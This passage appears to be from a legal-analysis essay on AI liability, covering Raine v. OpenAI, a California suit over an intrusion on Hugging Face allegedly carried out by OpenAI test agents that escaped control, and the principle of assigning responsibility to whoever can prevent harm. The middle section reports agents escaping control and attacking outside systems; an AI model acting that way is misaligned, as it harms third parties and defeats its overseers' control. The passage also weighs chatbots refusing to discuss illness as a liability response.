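### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that OpenAI could have blocked his conversations about self-harm with technology it used to block requests for copyrighted material, but chose not to.

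In its formal answer in November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. Among other defences, the company blamed Adam's misuse of the product and called his use unauthorised and unforeseeable. Its terms required people under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting around its safeguards. OpenAI also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way it was designed to work.

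The argument about Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts concerns what would have happened without ChatGPT. If he would have died at around the same time anyway, it is hard to say that ChatGPT caused his death. His parents still have to show that ChatGPT made a difference, even under the eggshell skull rule. But if it did, the rule means that his unusual vulnerability isn't much of a defence.

The misuse argument looks weaker, because in California misuse completely excuses a manufacturer only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. Teenagers often ignore terms of service, and people in distress often confide in chatbots. A jury could still reduce the damages if it found that less extraordinary misuse was partly to blame.

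OpenAI can present the 100 or more messages about seeking help as a safeguard that worked, but the family can say that a system which detected the danger so many times should have done something else, such as ending the conversation.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, grouped the case with similar suits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counts 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counts 12. Murphy put them on hold until a trial judge was appointed. The plaintiffs are relying on traditional theories of product liability, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). It was still unsettled whether those theories would succeed when KQED published *Families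 Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) on 1 December 2026.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face intrusion

No user can share the blame for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment, without the safeguards in its public products, and that it ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

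Bonta also thinks people and organisations that use the internet shouldn't have to bear the cost of defending themselves against AI companies' unsafe experiments.

The suit relies on California's ban on unfair business practices and on *public nuisance* law, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation of the business-practices law. The state can bring a public nuisance claim without identifying everyone the agents left worse off, so the claim is partly about a hazard. The EU's directive wouldn't have compensated Hugging Face even if the attack had taken place in Europe, because only people, not companies, count as injured parties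 under it.

Much of the case is about what OpenAI knew. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. In a statement reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. It also said it had cooperated constructively with Bonta's office, whereas the complaint accuses it of stonewalling.

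If all the labs share the problem, that is a good reason to have rules for all of them. It is weak evidence that the attack was unforeseeable, and may even suggest that it was foreseeable. The suit was less than three weeks old at the start of December, so its allegations remained untested.

### Should responsibility follow the power to prevent harm?

Both suits draw on the idea that whoever is best able to prevent a harm should answer for it. Roger Traynor, a judge on California's Supreme Court, made a famous version of this argument in 1944, after an exploding Coca-Cola bottle injured a waitress. He argued that responsibility should fall wherever it would most reduce the danger from defective products. A bottler can inspect its bottles and learn from earlier explosions, while a waitress can do very little. His colleagues decided the case on narrower grounds, but the court adopted strict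 liability for defective products in 1963.

The argument applies well to chatbots. A developer can look for patterns across millions of conversations and change the system for everyone, while a user sees only his own conversations, sometimes when he is least able to judge them. Prevention can also take little effort, as when Hua and colleagues stopped chatbots from giving premature self-care advice with one short instruction.

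Developers reply that they can't foresee every use. A woman is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman in a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it couldn't have known what he was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. This reply is strongest when the danger depends on a plan the user doesn't reveal. To prevent every such crime, a company would have to monitor everyone's conversations closely and report many innocent people.

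A company's defence that it could not have predicted a user's behaviour is much weaker when it has seen the warning signs. *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions that British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a school shooting, alleging that the company failed to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, the dispute is about what OpenAI should have done with its information rather than whether it could have predicted a stranger's behaviour.

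The law also doesn't usually require a company to foresee the exact harm. The employer in *Smith v Leech Brain* could have foreseen a burn but not cancer. Similarly, OpenAI couldn't have predicted Adam Raine's conversations, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can expect some of them to be suicidal teenagers.

The new EU directive gives manufacturers a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can restrict this defence. The company's own knowledge doesn't matter. The relevant time covers both the product's launch and any period when the manufacturer still controls it. A developer that keeps updating its chatbot therefore can't defend itself indefinitely by showing that the defect was undiscoverable at launch.

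But the power to prevent harm can't be the only test. A pharmacist who could have caught a chatbot's bad advice didn't create the danger or profit from the chatbot. Developers also lose much of their power once people can download a model and remove its safeguards. And a company that must pay for every harm, but gets no credit for the people it helps, may make its chatbot refuse to discuss illness at all, which would prevent some injuries but leave other people without any advice.

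A more plausible principle is that responsibility should go mainly to whoever set up the interaction and could reasonably have made it safer. This will often be the developer, but not always. In the benefits office, the developer supplied a chatbot that gave mostly correct answers, and the office closed the telephone line. The office should therefore answer for the twelve, unless keeping the line open would have cost far more than the office could reasonably afford.
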